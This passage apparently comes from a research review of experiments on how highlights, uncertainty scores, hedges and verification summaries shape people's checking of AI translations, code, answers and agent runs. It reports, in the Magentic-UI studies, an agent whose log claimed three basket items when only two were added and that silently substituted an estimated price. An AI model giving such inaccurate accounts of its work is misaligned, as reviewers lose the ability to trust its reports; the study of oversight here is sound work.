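| Dutch, uncertainty | 22% → 20% | 12% → 8% |

Italian translators edited 5% of the text without highlights and 12% to 16% with them. Editing increased in the highlighted passages, but it increased proportionally more elsewhere. The highlights indicated where the problems were, but displaying them mainly led translators to edit more overall.

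In Dutch, editing fell from 14% of the text to between 9% and 11%. Translators changed highlighted passages about as often as before but edited less of the rest, which the previous section called relying on the absence of a flag. Among the people who saw them, the oracle highlights had a similar lift in both languages, 4.6 in Italian and 4.3 in Dutch. An evaluator with only those two numbers would have concluded that the highlights worked the same way in both languages.

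However, the Dutch result may depend on one person. The paper breaks the figures down by translator speed, and each speed group had only one Dutch translator without highlights. The average-speed translator changed 32% of the social media text, compared with 7% for the fast translator and 18% for the slow one, and the pattern in the biomedical text was similar. Without the average-speed translator, the rate for the no-highlight group would be about 9%, and the fall would disappear. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may explain the contrast between the languages, but three people per condition is too few to support that. The Italian increase is better supported because it appears at all three speeds.

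### Which errors the translators fixed

Translators without highlights corrected 44% of the planted errors. Those with oracle highlights corrected 63%, and those with either kind of automatic highlight corrected 60%. The paper reports this gain as 16–20%, meaning percentage points. Translators with highlights corrected about 40% more errors than those without.

It is less clear that they did so because the highlights pointed to the errors. The uncertainty highlights covered every planted error in both languages, while the oracle highlights covered 65% and the trained model's 62%, yet the uncertainty group did no better than the others at correcting them. Translators with oracle highlights fixed one wrong acronym 58% of the time, although it was highlighted in neither language, and nobody without highlights fixed it. A second wrong acronym in the same passage was highlighted in Dutch, which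 may have drawn attention to the first.

The trained model's highlights better fit the explanation that highlights help by pointing to errors. For the six errors they marked in both languages, the correction rate was 61% without highlights and 78% with them. For the three errors they marked in neither language, the rate was 39% without highlights and 36% with them. There were few errors in each group, but the results suggest that the overall gain came partly from the marks and partly from more careful editing in general.

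The planted errors were only a small part of what was wrong with the drafts. The graders also counted the serious errors that remained in 148 randomly chosen passages. The figures are averages per translator:

| Serious errors remaining | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited draft | 55 | 39 |
| No highlights | 19 | 24 |
| Oracle highlights | 6 | 32 |
| Trained-model highlights | 28 | 30 |
| Uncertainty highlights | 42 | 18 |

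Italian translators with uncertainty highlights changed more than twice as much text as those without highlights, and they left more than twice as many serious errors. The oracle highlights did best by a wide margin in Italian but worst in Dutch, where the uncertainty highlights did best. Each number comes from three translators, so some of these differences are surely due to who ended up in which group. Still, these results make it hard to treat the amount of editing as a measure of how many errors people removed.

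Highlights didn't make the work faster overall either. Differences between individuals mattered more than the type of highlight. When the researchers compared each person's speed with and without highlights, two-thirds were slower with them on biomedical texts, some taking twice as long, while two-thirds were faster with them on social media posts. The researchers suggest that translators may stop to check terminology when a medical term is highlighted, whereas they can quickly fix an awkward phrase in a post.

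The translators rated the highlights, including the oracle highlights, as reasonably accurate but not useful. Most said that the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, which conflicts with the Italian edit rates and the results for the planted errors. Some also said that after noticing errors the highlights had missed, they started "disregarding the highlights to focus on checking each sentence".

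### Highlights in AI-written code

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, had already tried something similar with programmers. The study used Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote short and often faulty pieces of code, and 16 of the 30 participants had never used an AI coding tool. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how good current models' flags are, but its design is still instructive.

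Each participant repaired Codex's solutions to three practice problems, with up to ten minutes for each. One solution had no highlights. In another, highlights marked tokens (the small pieces in which a model writes text) to which Codex had assigned a low probability. In the third, they marked tokens that programmers were likely to change, according to the researchers' edit model. The two methods highlighted almost the same amount of code across the three problems (205 and 203 characters), so the comparison between them varied only the location of the highlights.

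Codex's own probabilities were a poor guide to where the errors were. When a model names a new variable, it can choose among many good names, so each one gets a low probability although none is wrong. The highlights often marked such choices and the first words of functions and loops. They missed obvious errors, including a function with the wrong name.

The "edit model" was a tally of human edits, not a trained predictor. Nine other programmers had already repaired the same Codex solutions, six per problem, and the researchers highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. For one problem, the highlights marked exactly the two places that needed correction. Vasconcelos and colleagues call this a "best-case" scenario, and it is close to an oracle. An agent handing over new work would have no such repairs to draw on.

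| | No highlights | Low probability | Predicted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | n/a | 74% | 35% |
| The same tokens left unchanged by people without highlights | n/a | 77% | 54% |

The low-probability highlights gave no benefit over no highlights. People finished significantly faster with highlights of predicted edits than with low-probability highlights, but the advantage over no highlights was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). The time limit probably hid some of the difference, since 70% of participants reached it in the no-highlight and low-probability conditions and 44% in the predicted-edit condition. The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant.

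The last two rows of the table compare the same tokens with and without highlights, as Sarti and colleagues' projection does. People left 54% of the predicted-edit tokens unchanged without highlights and 35% with them. The paper's averages also imply that people left about 87% of the other tokens unchanged in both conditions. So these highlights increased editing only in the marked places, unlike the highlights the Italian translators saw. People left 77% of the low-probability tokens unchanged without highlights and 74% with them, so they seem to have looked at the poor flags and mostly ignored them.

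Even near-oracle highlights could not flag missing code, because a highlight needs some text to mark. One problem asked for a program that converts numbers to base 7, and Codex's solution added an unwanted zero to every answer. The only highlight was on that zero. Deleting the zero was enough to pass all the tests participants could run, but the program still failed in a special case that Codex had left out. Three of the nine people with this highlight submitted the program with that flaw, as did two of the 11 without highlights, so there is no good evidence that the highlight caused the mistake. A written report could at least have mentioned that the special case was missing.

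### Five checks with U-Lens

Both of these studies let people change as much as they liked within the time they had. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead fixed the number of checks people made. It asked 18 people, aged 18 to 26, to imagine passing AI-written background material to a teammate. Each person reviewed two texts on the same kind of subject, such as two biographies, and had to make exactly five checks on each. A check could mean opening a Wikipedia page, asking an AI model, judging a statement from memory or deferring judgment.

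For one text, participants saw a plain confidence cue that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. For the other, they used U-Lens, which lists doubtful items in order of priority. An item could be a phrase, a sentence, a longer passage or a tension between two statements. Clicking on an item opened a card that explained what might be wrong and suggested how to check it. U-Lens is more like the flags in the clinic agent's message than a coloured highlight is, because it gives a reason for each doubt.

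Readers had five checks per text and wasted an average of 0.13 of them with U-Lens and 1.75 with the confidence labels. Because the limit was the same for everyone, the difference can't come from some readers having more checks. Readers inspected about ten items with U-Lens and 12 with the labels, and 92% of the items they inspected with U-Lens contained errors, compared with 50% with the labels. They also finished faster with U-Lens, in 22 minutes instead of 29.

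(The averages are slightly odd. Two wasted checks among 18 people would give 0.11 and three would give 0.17, whereas two among 16 people would give the reported 0.13. Other averages from the logs also fit 16 people, although the paper elsewhere counts 90 checks with U-Lens, which is five for each of 18.)

Few checks were wasted, even though U-Lens was designed to work without being given the locations of the errors. A statistical model scored most items using signals from the language model that wrote the text, such as its uncertainty about each word. The researchers had fitted the statistical model on 120 other texts and tested it on 30 more, where its AUROC was 0.726, which is useful but far from perfect. The confidence labels came from the same statistical model applied to whole sentences, for which its AUROC was only 0.650.

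The results look better than we would expect from such a ranking. In the 30 test texts, 19% of items were wrong. If the scores for wrong and sound items follow normal distributions, an AUROC of 0.726 implies that slightly under half of the items in the top tenth of the ranking would be wrong. Yet about 97% of the checks that people made with U-Lens fell on errors. The researchers screened out nearly flawless texts, which may partly explain the difference, since the study texts may have had more errors than the test texts. Even with the plain labels, 65% of checks fell on errors. The explanations on the cards may also have helped people choose which items to check. And a check on a passage is more likely to count as a success than a check on a phrase or sentence, because a longer piece of text is more likely to contain an error.

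Mei and colleagues don't report how many errors the texts contained, so we can't work out how many checks a reader checking at random would have wasted. The flags and the answer key could also share some mistakes, because the AI model GPT-5.4 contributed to both. It labelled the scoring model's training data. For the answer key, the researchers identified errors with existing automated methods, used GPT-5.4 to cross-check and add to the results, and had one researcher verify them. If GPT-5.4 tends to misjudge certain kinds of claims, the flags could look more accurate than they are.

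Better allocation of checks did not clearly lead to better judgments. People correctly judged 72.5% of the items they checked with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because almost every item they checked with U-Lens was wrong, 72.5% is also a rough estimate of d, the chance that a check catches an error that is there. By that estimate, people who checked a wrong item failed to recognise the error more than a quarter of the time.

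These percentages understate the benefit of U-Lens because they also credit readers for correctly judging a sound claim to be sound, which doesn't find an error. With U-Lens, readers made about 3.6 correct judgments per text on average, and at most 0.13 of those concerned sound items, so they recognised at least 3.5 erroneous items. With the labels, they made about 3.1 correct judgments in total, some of which probably confirmed sound claims. These are not counts of distinct errors, because several items can overlap the same error. The paper also doesn't report how many errors remained in the text that participants passed on. It rates the quality of their handover notes, which was higher with U-Lens, but a clear note can accompany a text that still contains many errors.

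Some participants worried about what U-Lens hadn't marked. One said about an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another, when not in a hurry, made an extra effort to search the unmarked parts for anything it had missed.

### What the designs show about allocation

The experiments give good evidence that flags can change which items people work on, and that this is not just a side effect of people doing more. The code study kept the amount of highlighting equal and found that people responded to one set of highlights and hardly at all to the other. U-Lens kept the number of checks equal and found far fewer wasted ones. Such controls are necessary because informative highlights also led the Italian translators to edit much more of the unhighlighted text.

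The evidence that people end up with more accurate work is weaker. The best evidence is the gain on planted errors in the translation study, though part of that gain may come from people taking greater care. The code study found no significant improvement in tests passed, and U-Lens did not measure the accuracy of the final text.

None of the studies showed people random flags. Sarti and colleagues used random highlights only to calculate what chance would produce. Random highlights might also have raised the correction rate above 44%, by reminding people that the draft contained mistakes. A study could test this by giving one group as many random flags as another group gets real ones. If both groups correct the same number of errors, the location of the flags isn't helping. Adding a group with oracle flags would show how much better flags could help, and giving every group the same fixed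 number of checks would stop any group from doing better by checking more.

U-Lens also differed from its comparison condition in several ways. It had smaller items, a ranked list, explanations and advice on how to check. The study doesn't show which of these reduced the wasted checks, or whether a plain list of the same items would have done as well. This matters for designing verification reports because a list is much quicker to read than a set of cards, and eight of the 18 participants complained that the cards contained too much or were repetitive.

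### Edits as a stand-in for errors

The translation and code studies both treat people's edits as a guide to what is wrong. Edits are easy to log and require no answer key, but people also change things that are not wrong. A programmer may rename a variable, or a translator may prefer another phrase. They also leave errors in place because they don't notice them. Flags trained on edits would then miss the mistakes that are hardest to see, as Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge, and those are the ones most worth flagging for a reviewer.

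The oracle highlights in *QE4PE* had this weakness. They marked only what at least two of three professionals had changed, so they missed about a third of the planted errors and were much less reliable as a guide to errors than to edits.

People also disagree about what to change. Sarti and colleagues compared each of the earlier translators with the consensus of all three. Agreement averaged only 0.53 for Italian and 0.55 for Dutch, where 1 is perfect, even though each translator's own edits counted toward the consensus. In the code study, at least two-thirds of the first group had changed every token that the edit model highlighted, but fewer than half of the later participants without highlights did so. The time limit may explain some of that drop. In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested 14 ways of flagging translation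 errors against several sets of human labels. They found that the choice of labels affected the methods' scores, and they warn against relying on a single annotator.

Planted errors avoid most of these problems because the researchers know where the errors are. But planted errors can favour some kinds of flags over others. The uncertainty highlights in *QE4PE* marked every planted error but were much worse at predicting what translators would change in the rest of the text. This is probably because the researchers had inserted words the translation model would not have produced, and its uncertainty was high there. When the model makes its own errors, its uncertainty is sometimes very low, so the highlights can miss them.

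## Experiments that state uncertainty in words or scores

An AI system can also express uncertainty directly, with a percentage beside an answer or a phrase such as "I'm not sure". In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested what people do with such scores. They gave 192 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether fever is a common symptom of jock itch, along with an AI model's answers, half of which were wrong. Before deciding, people could open links in the answer or use a search box beside it, and the researchers logged both.

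One group of 48 saw only the answers. The other three groups, also of 48, saw the same answers with uncertainty displayed in one of three ways:

- **Whole answer:** a single percentage, which the model gave when asked to rate its response.
- **Each step:** a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage from the model.
- **Each word:** red shading, which was darker where the model had given a word a lower probability.

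Even the whole-answer score can work as a flag here, because a person judging eight answers can see which ones have the highest uncertainty.

### More agreement or less checking, but no gain in accuracy

| | No scores | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Final answers correct | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

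Word-level shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose by about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers, so the shading didn't help people tell which answers to accept. The increase was only just statistically significant, in a study with many comparisons.

Step-level scores left agreement unchanged but reduced outside checking. People opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without scores, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. The other two displays had no significant effect on either measure. Both measures cover only how much people checked. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

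The scores may also have changed which answers people checked. With step-level scores, people searched the web for 34% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones. They also opened links more often when the answer was wrong (20% versus 12%). These two link estimates come from a separate statistical model and run lower than the overall 32%. With whole-answer scores, people reported searching for 51% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. The researchers found no significant differences in checking between wrong and right answers with word-level shading or without scores.

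This suggests that the two coarser displays helped people choose what to check, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because a significant difference in one group and a non-significant one in another don't show that the groups differ. Showing that requires testing whether the effect of the AI being right or wrong varies between groups, which is called an interaction. Villavicencio and colleagues report a significant interaction for the use of links but not for web searches, and they found none for agreement.

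They offer two explanations for the lack of improvement in accuracy. One is that the scores may have been poor, because models tend to be overconfident. But the whole-answer scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. The four wrong answers had uncertainties of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, while three of the right ones had 52%, 21% and 7%. In 11 of the 12 possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the wrong one had the higher uncertainty. Someone who reversed the AI's answer whenever its uncertainty exceeded 50% would have got five of these seven questions right without looking anything up.

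The other explanation is that the questions were hard to settle even with a search engine. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. In the checking rule's terms, d was low, meaning that people often looked in the right place and still didn't recognise the error.

### When a second query gives the right answer

Flags improved accuracy in an experiment where checking was easy. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 120 people to three versions of an AI search tool built on GPT-3, an early model. People used the tool to decide which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. The first two comparisons were routine, but in the third the tool often answered the first query with a wrong cargo figure.

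One group saw plain text, another saw a red highlight on each measurement the model had given a probability of 50% or less, and the last group also saw green highlights on the other measurements. On the third task, 26% of people with plain text chose the right vehicle, compared with 53% of those with only red highlights and 58% of those with both colours.

This experiment also provides a direct measure of allocation. Some people asked for the entire comparison in their first query, and the researchers counted how many of them then asked a meaningful follow-up question:

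| | Second task, answer right | Third task, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Coloured highlights | 5 of 24 | 15 of 31 |

People with plain text followed up equally rarely whether the answer was right or wrong. People with highlights followed up more than twice as often as the plain-text group when the answer was wrong, but only a little more often when it was right. On the routine tasks, the groups did not differ significantly in total queries, so the highlights did not simply make people check everything.

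But the design favoured the highlights. The researchers chose a last task in which wrong figures were likely to come with low confidence. They also gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in that task, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right answer. This made d high, whereas people checking the medical questions had to find and interpret the evidence themselves. Only one task was faulty, and about half of the people who received a wrong answer with highlights still didn't follow up.

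The three groups rated the tool's reliability similarly, with averages of 3.8 to 4.1 out of 5, so trust ratings alone would not have revealed an effect that doubled accuracy.

### Hedges placed at random

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues tested hedges that carried no information about which answers were wrong. They asked 404 people eight medical questions, four of which an AI had answered correctly and four incorrectly. Two groups saw hedges on a random half of the AI's answers. One group's hedges were in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…", and the other's were impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems…". A third group saw the AI's answers without hedges, and a fourth worked without the AI.

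First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 81% to 75% and raised accuracy from 64% to 73%. Impersonal hedges had smaller, statistically insignificant effects in the same direction. People who worked without the AI got 74% correct, which was as accurate as any group that used it.

People in the first-person group also reported searching the web for more of the hedged answers (34%) than of the others (23%). Following the hedges couldn't have helped them choose which answers to recheck, because the researchers had placed the hedges at random.

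To see why accuracy improved anyway, we can split the results by whether the AI was right. The table shows the share of people's final answers that were correct.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI, no hedges | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 93% | 44% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 95% | 33% |
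| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83% | 48% |

People who saw no hedges accepted two-thirds of the AI's wrong answers. The AI was wrong half the time, so they trusted it far too much, and almost anything that made them more sceptical would have helped. The first-person group did better than they did even on wrong answers that had no hedge (44% against 33%). The hedges seem to have made that group more careful in general, much as a blanket caveat can help a reader who underestimates the error rate.

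Whether hedging helps depends on how many answers are wrong. In the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by about eight points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by three or four when the AI was right. If people reacted the same way elsewhere, adding a first-person hedge to a random answer would lower accuracy on average if fewer than about 30% of answers were wrong. For impersonal hedges, the threshold would be about 43%. In the clinic analysis, 15% of claims were wrong, which is well below both thresholds. These figures are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of small differences, but they show why a result from a test with 50% errors may not hold for a more reliable agent.

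Kim and colleagues measured volume, accuracy and trust, and found no significant difference between the hedged and unhedged groups in how often people used outside sources. People also reported more checking in the questionnaires than the logs recorded. Depending on the group, they said they had read the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, but they opened a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source. An evaluator who relied on people's own reports would therefore greatly overestimate how much they checked.

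The size of these effects may also depend on the setting. *Rel-A.I* (2024) found that people's reliance on phrases such as "I think it's…" varied with their earlier interactions with the system, how human it seemed and the subject of the question.

### What hedged wording does to people's beliefs

A hedge can change what people believe about an answer even if they don't look anything up. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 people, who read a question and an AI's answer with an explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

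People who read the AI's ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60 (chance is 0.5). The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about errors that the wording of the explanations didn't convey.

In a second experiment, the answers stated that the AI was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and the explanations varied in length. Both the wording and the length strongly affected people's confidence. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of confidence. A detailed account of an agent's checks could likewise make a reader more confident in all of the work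 without helping her tell which parts are wrong.

The researchers then tested whether wording that matched the model's internal confidence would help. They had shown the three levels of confidence equally often for each question, so they selected the cases in which the wording matched. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. No participant used a system in which the wording consistently matched the model's confidence, although UC Irvine (2025), in its announcement of the study, describes the wording as "linked to the LLM's internal confidence". The improvement is therefore a simulation based on real judgments, and it may underestimate the benefit of such a system, since people who used one for a while might learn that its hedges are worth following.

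Steyvers and colleagues measured how much participants believed the AI's answers, not whether they checked them. They told participants in the short-answer experiments not to look up the answers. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also gave their own answers, which were no more accurate than the AI's.

### How a score can replace a check

A reliable score can give someone a good reason not to check a claim. But people may also treat reading the score as a check, and skip a claim that they should look up under the checking rule.

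Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the step-level diagram as a form of "internal verification" instead of checking outside sources. The diagram resembles the result of a review because it lists arguments for and against the answer and scores each one. But the same model produced the answer, the arguments and the scores, so if it gets a fact wrong, it may also give that fact a reassuring score.

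Two other results fit this explanation. People with the step-level diagram searched less but took about as long per question as everyone else, so they may have spent the time studying the diagram. Twelve people in that group explained afterwards why they had not verified answers, compared with five in the whole-answer group and four in the word-level group. One wrote that the AI tool had summarised "all key information". However, the three displays differed in layout and in how the researchers obtained the scores, as well as in how finely they divided the answer. The diagram's extra arguments may have discouraged checking more than the scores did.

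Using scores in place of checks does harm only if people stop checking wrong answers. Suppose people without scores searched equally often whether the answer was right or wrong, about 34% of the time. Then people with step-level scores searched just as often when the answer was wrong and half as often when it was right, so they gave up only unneeded checks of right answers.

People can't have stopped opening links only on right answers. If they had, the overall fall from 56% to 32% would have left them opening links on 56% of wrong answers and 8% of right ones, a ratio of seven to one. The actual ratio was less than two to one. They probably also skipped some useful checks, although participants reported that some of the links were broken or irrelevant.

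Relying on a score makes more sense when it comes from a real check. *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 26 film-makers, journalists and other creative professionals who used an AI assistant to develop stories about climate change. The assistant supplied quotations from research documents. In one version, a program compared each quotation with its source and underlined it in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial match or red for a weak one. Clicking the quotation opened the source at the right place.

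The researchers reviewed all 84 quotations flagged with yellow or red underlines and confirmed that 79 were wrong, mostly because the AI had invented them or attributed them to the wrong source. They did not review the other 1,256, so it is unknown how many wrong quotations the flags missed. A green underline means only that the words appear in the document, which may itself be outdated or mistaken.

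Participants hovered over citations six times as often with the colours, an average of 21 times instead of 3.5. But about 95% of these hovers were on the coloured underlines, which the version without colours lacked. Both versions had numbered badges that showed source details. Hovers on these badges fell from about 90 in total to 30 with the colours, so people may have looked at the colours instead.

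Opening the source is a better measure of checking. Participants did so an average of 2.6 times with the colours and 1.8 times without. This difference was not significant, although they made more visits of under 30 seconds with the colours. They paid more attention to doubtful quotations, hovering more often over each low-confidence underline than over each high-confidence one. The study did not measure whether the finished scripts contained fewer errors. Participants' trust in the assistant rose from 4.6 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale.

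Asking an agent to explain its answer is another check that may not be independent. Asisof, Sou and Nißen studied uncertainty cues and verification in *Keeping Agents Honest* (2026), using an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. They argue that cues such as "I'm not sure…" motivate people to verify answers. People who verified answers through the agent's explanations found the process more seamless than people who checked the information sources, but reported lower trust and reliance.

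This is some evidence against the worry that an agent's own explanations will always reassure people. But if people chose how to verify, those who already distrusted an answer may have been more likely to ask for an explanation, which makes the result hard to interpret. The findings also concern trust, reliance and user experience, so they don't show whether people verified the answers that were wrong.

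Habits may matter more than these experiments can show. *Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making* (2026) argues that people who use a system repeatedly develop policies for when to accept its output and when to verify it. Someone who answers eight questions in 20 minutes, and learns only at the end that some of the AI's answers were wrong, has little chance to find out whether they can rely on the AI's scores instead of checking.

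## Experiments in which people review an agent's finished task

The people in the experiments above judged a translation, a short program or the answer to a question. An agent's work is harder to review because the result depends on dozens of steps that the reviewer didn't watch. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people review such work, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Microsoft's Magentic-UI, operates a web browser for its user. It keeps a log of its plan, its actions and its reasons for them, along with summaries and screenshots.

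### What people missed in the agent's log

In the first study, each participant gave the agent three tasks at once: putting a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online basket, listing every tuna appetiser on a recipe website, and calculating what a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could change the agent's plan and try again, but the final result was still wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

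In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate instead. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two.

Participants found the log long and repetitive, and several looked only at the final result unless something in it seemed odd. They were therefore unlikely to check an estimated ticket price if it looked plausible. One participant did notice that the agent wasn't using the official website, but decided to trust it anyway.

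The second study tried three shorter summaries, which the researchers wrote by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's actions, and another was a paragraph with links to screenshots. The last was a "specification", which listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked paragraph and 65% with the specification.

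This ranking is uncertain because each design had its own questions and only two wrong answers, so the wrong answers shown with the specification may have been easier to catch. Participants also spent about nine minutes on each wrong answer with the specification, compared with seven for the flowchart and five for the paragraph, and they may have caught more errors because they looked for longer.

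When people explained why they had accepted a wrong answer, they most often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. One said that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But an agent can follow a sensible plan, open the right page and still read the wrong price from it.

### A list of requirements and assumptions

In the third study, the researchers compared the full log alone with a new interface that added a specification to it. Twelve new participants each reviewed eight answers, four with each version, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. In one wrong answer, the agent had calculated that a group would save $195 with annual passes to the Philadelphia Museum of Art, when the right figure was $265. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

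The new interface marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. The question marks and crosses were flags. The interface then listed the agent's assumptions. Clicking an item took the reader to the relevant log lines and screenshot.

The counts in the table follow from the averages that the paper reports. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

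| | Log alone | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when catching a wrong answer | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |

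Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. The researchers measure the difference with Hedges' g, which divides it by the typical spread of the results. A g of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. For accuracy, g was 0.18, and they conclude that the interface made no meaningful difference. People caught as many wrong answers with the log alone as with the interface, so the whole gain came from two right answers that people using only the log had rejected.

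When people caught an error, they were 41 seconds faster with the new interface (g = −0.65), but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are compatible with no time saving. People's confidence rose overall (g = 0.56), and it rose most when they accepted a wrong answer (g = 0.85). This last effect is the only one whose interval excludes zero, and only barely (0.01 to 1.88). The calculation also treats the 22 judgments as independent, although they came from only 12 people. The result is a reason to worry that such interfaces cause false confidence, but it doesn't prove that they do.

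The last two rows of the table also suggest that confidence was a poorer guide to whether an accepted answer was right when people used the new interface. Among people using the log alone, confidence averaged 5.0 for accepted answers that were right and 3.6 for those that were wrong. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8. Rechecking the answers they felt least sure about could therefore have helped people using the log alone find errors, but not people using the new interface.

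The green ticks may be partly responsible, as the researchers acknowledge. They placed the marks by hand and followed the agent's log even where it was false, so any requirement the agent claimed to have met got a tick. This is a fair imitation of a real verification report, since real agents make false claims too, but it means the interface could show a reassuring tick beside a requirement the agent hadn't met. The published results don't separate the errors marked with a question mark or a cross from those marked with a tick, so it is unclear whether people ignored correct warnings or trusted incorrect ticks.

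Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to settle, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. In terms of the checking rule, they chose checks that took little effort and were likely to give a clear answer, but paid too little attention to where an error was likely. Many also used the web to do the task themselves, which would have made the two versions look more alike than in everyday use, where few people would go to so much trouble.

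A more recent experiment had a better result. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 regular agent users to review finished runs that contained mistakes, some in the user's prompt and some in the agent's work. Participants detected more errors with an interactive diagram of the agent's steps than with only the prompt-based record.

The flowchart's poor results do not necessarily contradict this finding, because the two studies made different comparisons. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the flowchart with other summaries, and people had the full log in every case. Wu and colleagues found that the diagram led people to examine the process instead of only checking the output, and some of the errors could not be seen in the output. People succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence, so the diagram may have helped by giving them another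 source to compare rather than by pointing to the error.

### What happened to 71 silent defects

A silent defect is an error in finished work that passes the visible checks and produces no failure signal. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tracked step by step how people dealt with such errors. The 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, used a coding agent to write six short functions in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first version was correct for one function, silently defective for another and visibly broken for the third.

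The researchers planted all the defects and wrote hidden tests that participants' code had to pass before they could submit it. The correct code and the silently defective code passed these tests, while the visibly broken code failed and a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned all participants that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions.

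One function added up the charges on members' accounts. It should have subtracted refunds, but the silently defective version ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose this defect. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero.

One of the 72 silent-defect cases had no usable outcome, which leaves 71. The table follows them from the passing tests to a repair.

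| Stage reached | Cases | Cases that went no further |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's code passed the tests | 71 | 6 relied on the passing tests alone |
| The participant checked something else | 65 | 23 checked only in a general way |
| The participant checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 5 checked a risk unrelated to the defect |
| A check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 5 did not realise what the evidence meant |
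| The participant recognised the defect | 30 | 4 did not manage to repair it |
| The participant repaired the defect | 26 | – |

Two more people repaired the defect without a targeted check, which brings the total to 28 of 71, or 39%. (The paper's text attributes both repairs to reading and editing the code, while a caption attributes one of them to general checking.)

The largest loss came when people checked the work without looking for a specific problem. They reran an existing example, or asked the agent to check its own work without naming a risk. Such checks take time but have almost no chance of catching the error. In 92% of cases, participants did more than run the required tests, so measuring only how much they checked would have made nearly everyone appear to be reviewing the agent's work properly.

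In five cases, a participant ran a test that exposed the defect and saw the output, but didn't recognise that it was wrong. Some people using U-Lens had the same problem.

Participants' confidence was again a poor guide to whether a defect remained. In 34 of the 43 cases in which it did (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. Sixteen people repaired one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they repaired. But people who generally rated themselves as very thorough did not check more than others. An evaluator could therefore use these ratings to compare reviews by the same person, but not to compare different people.

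Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they found the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the defect, so the difference does not show that five more minutes of checking would find it.

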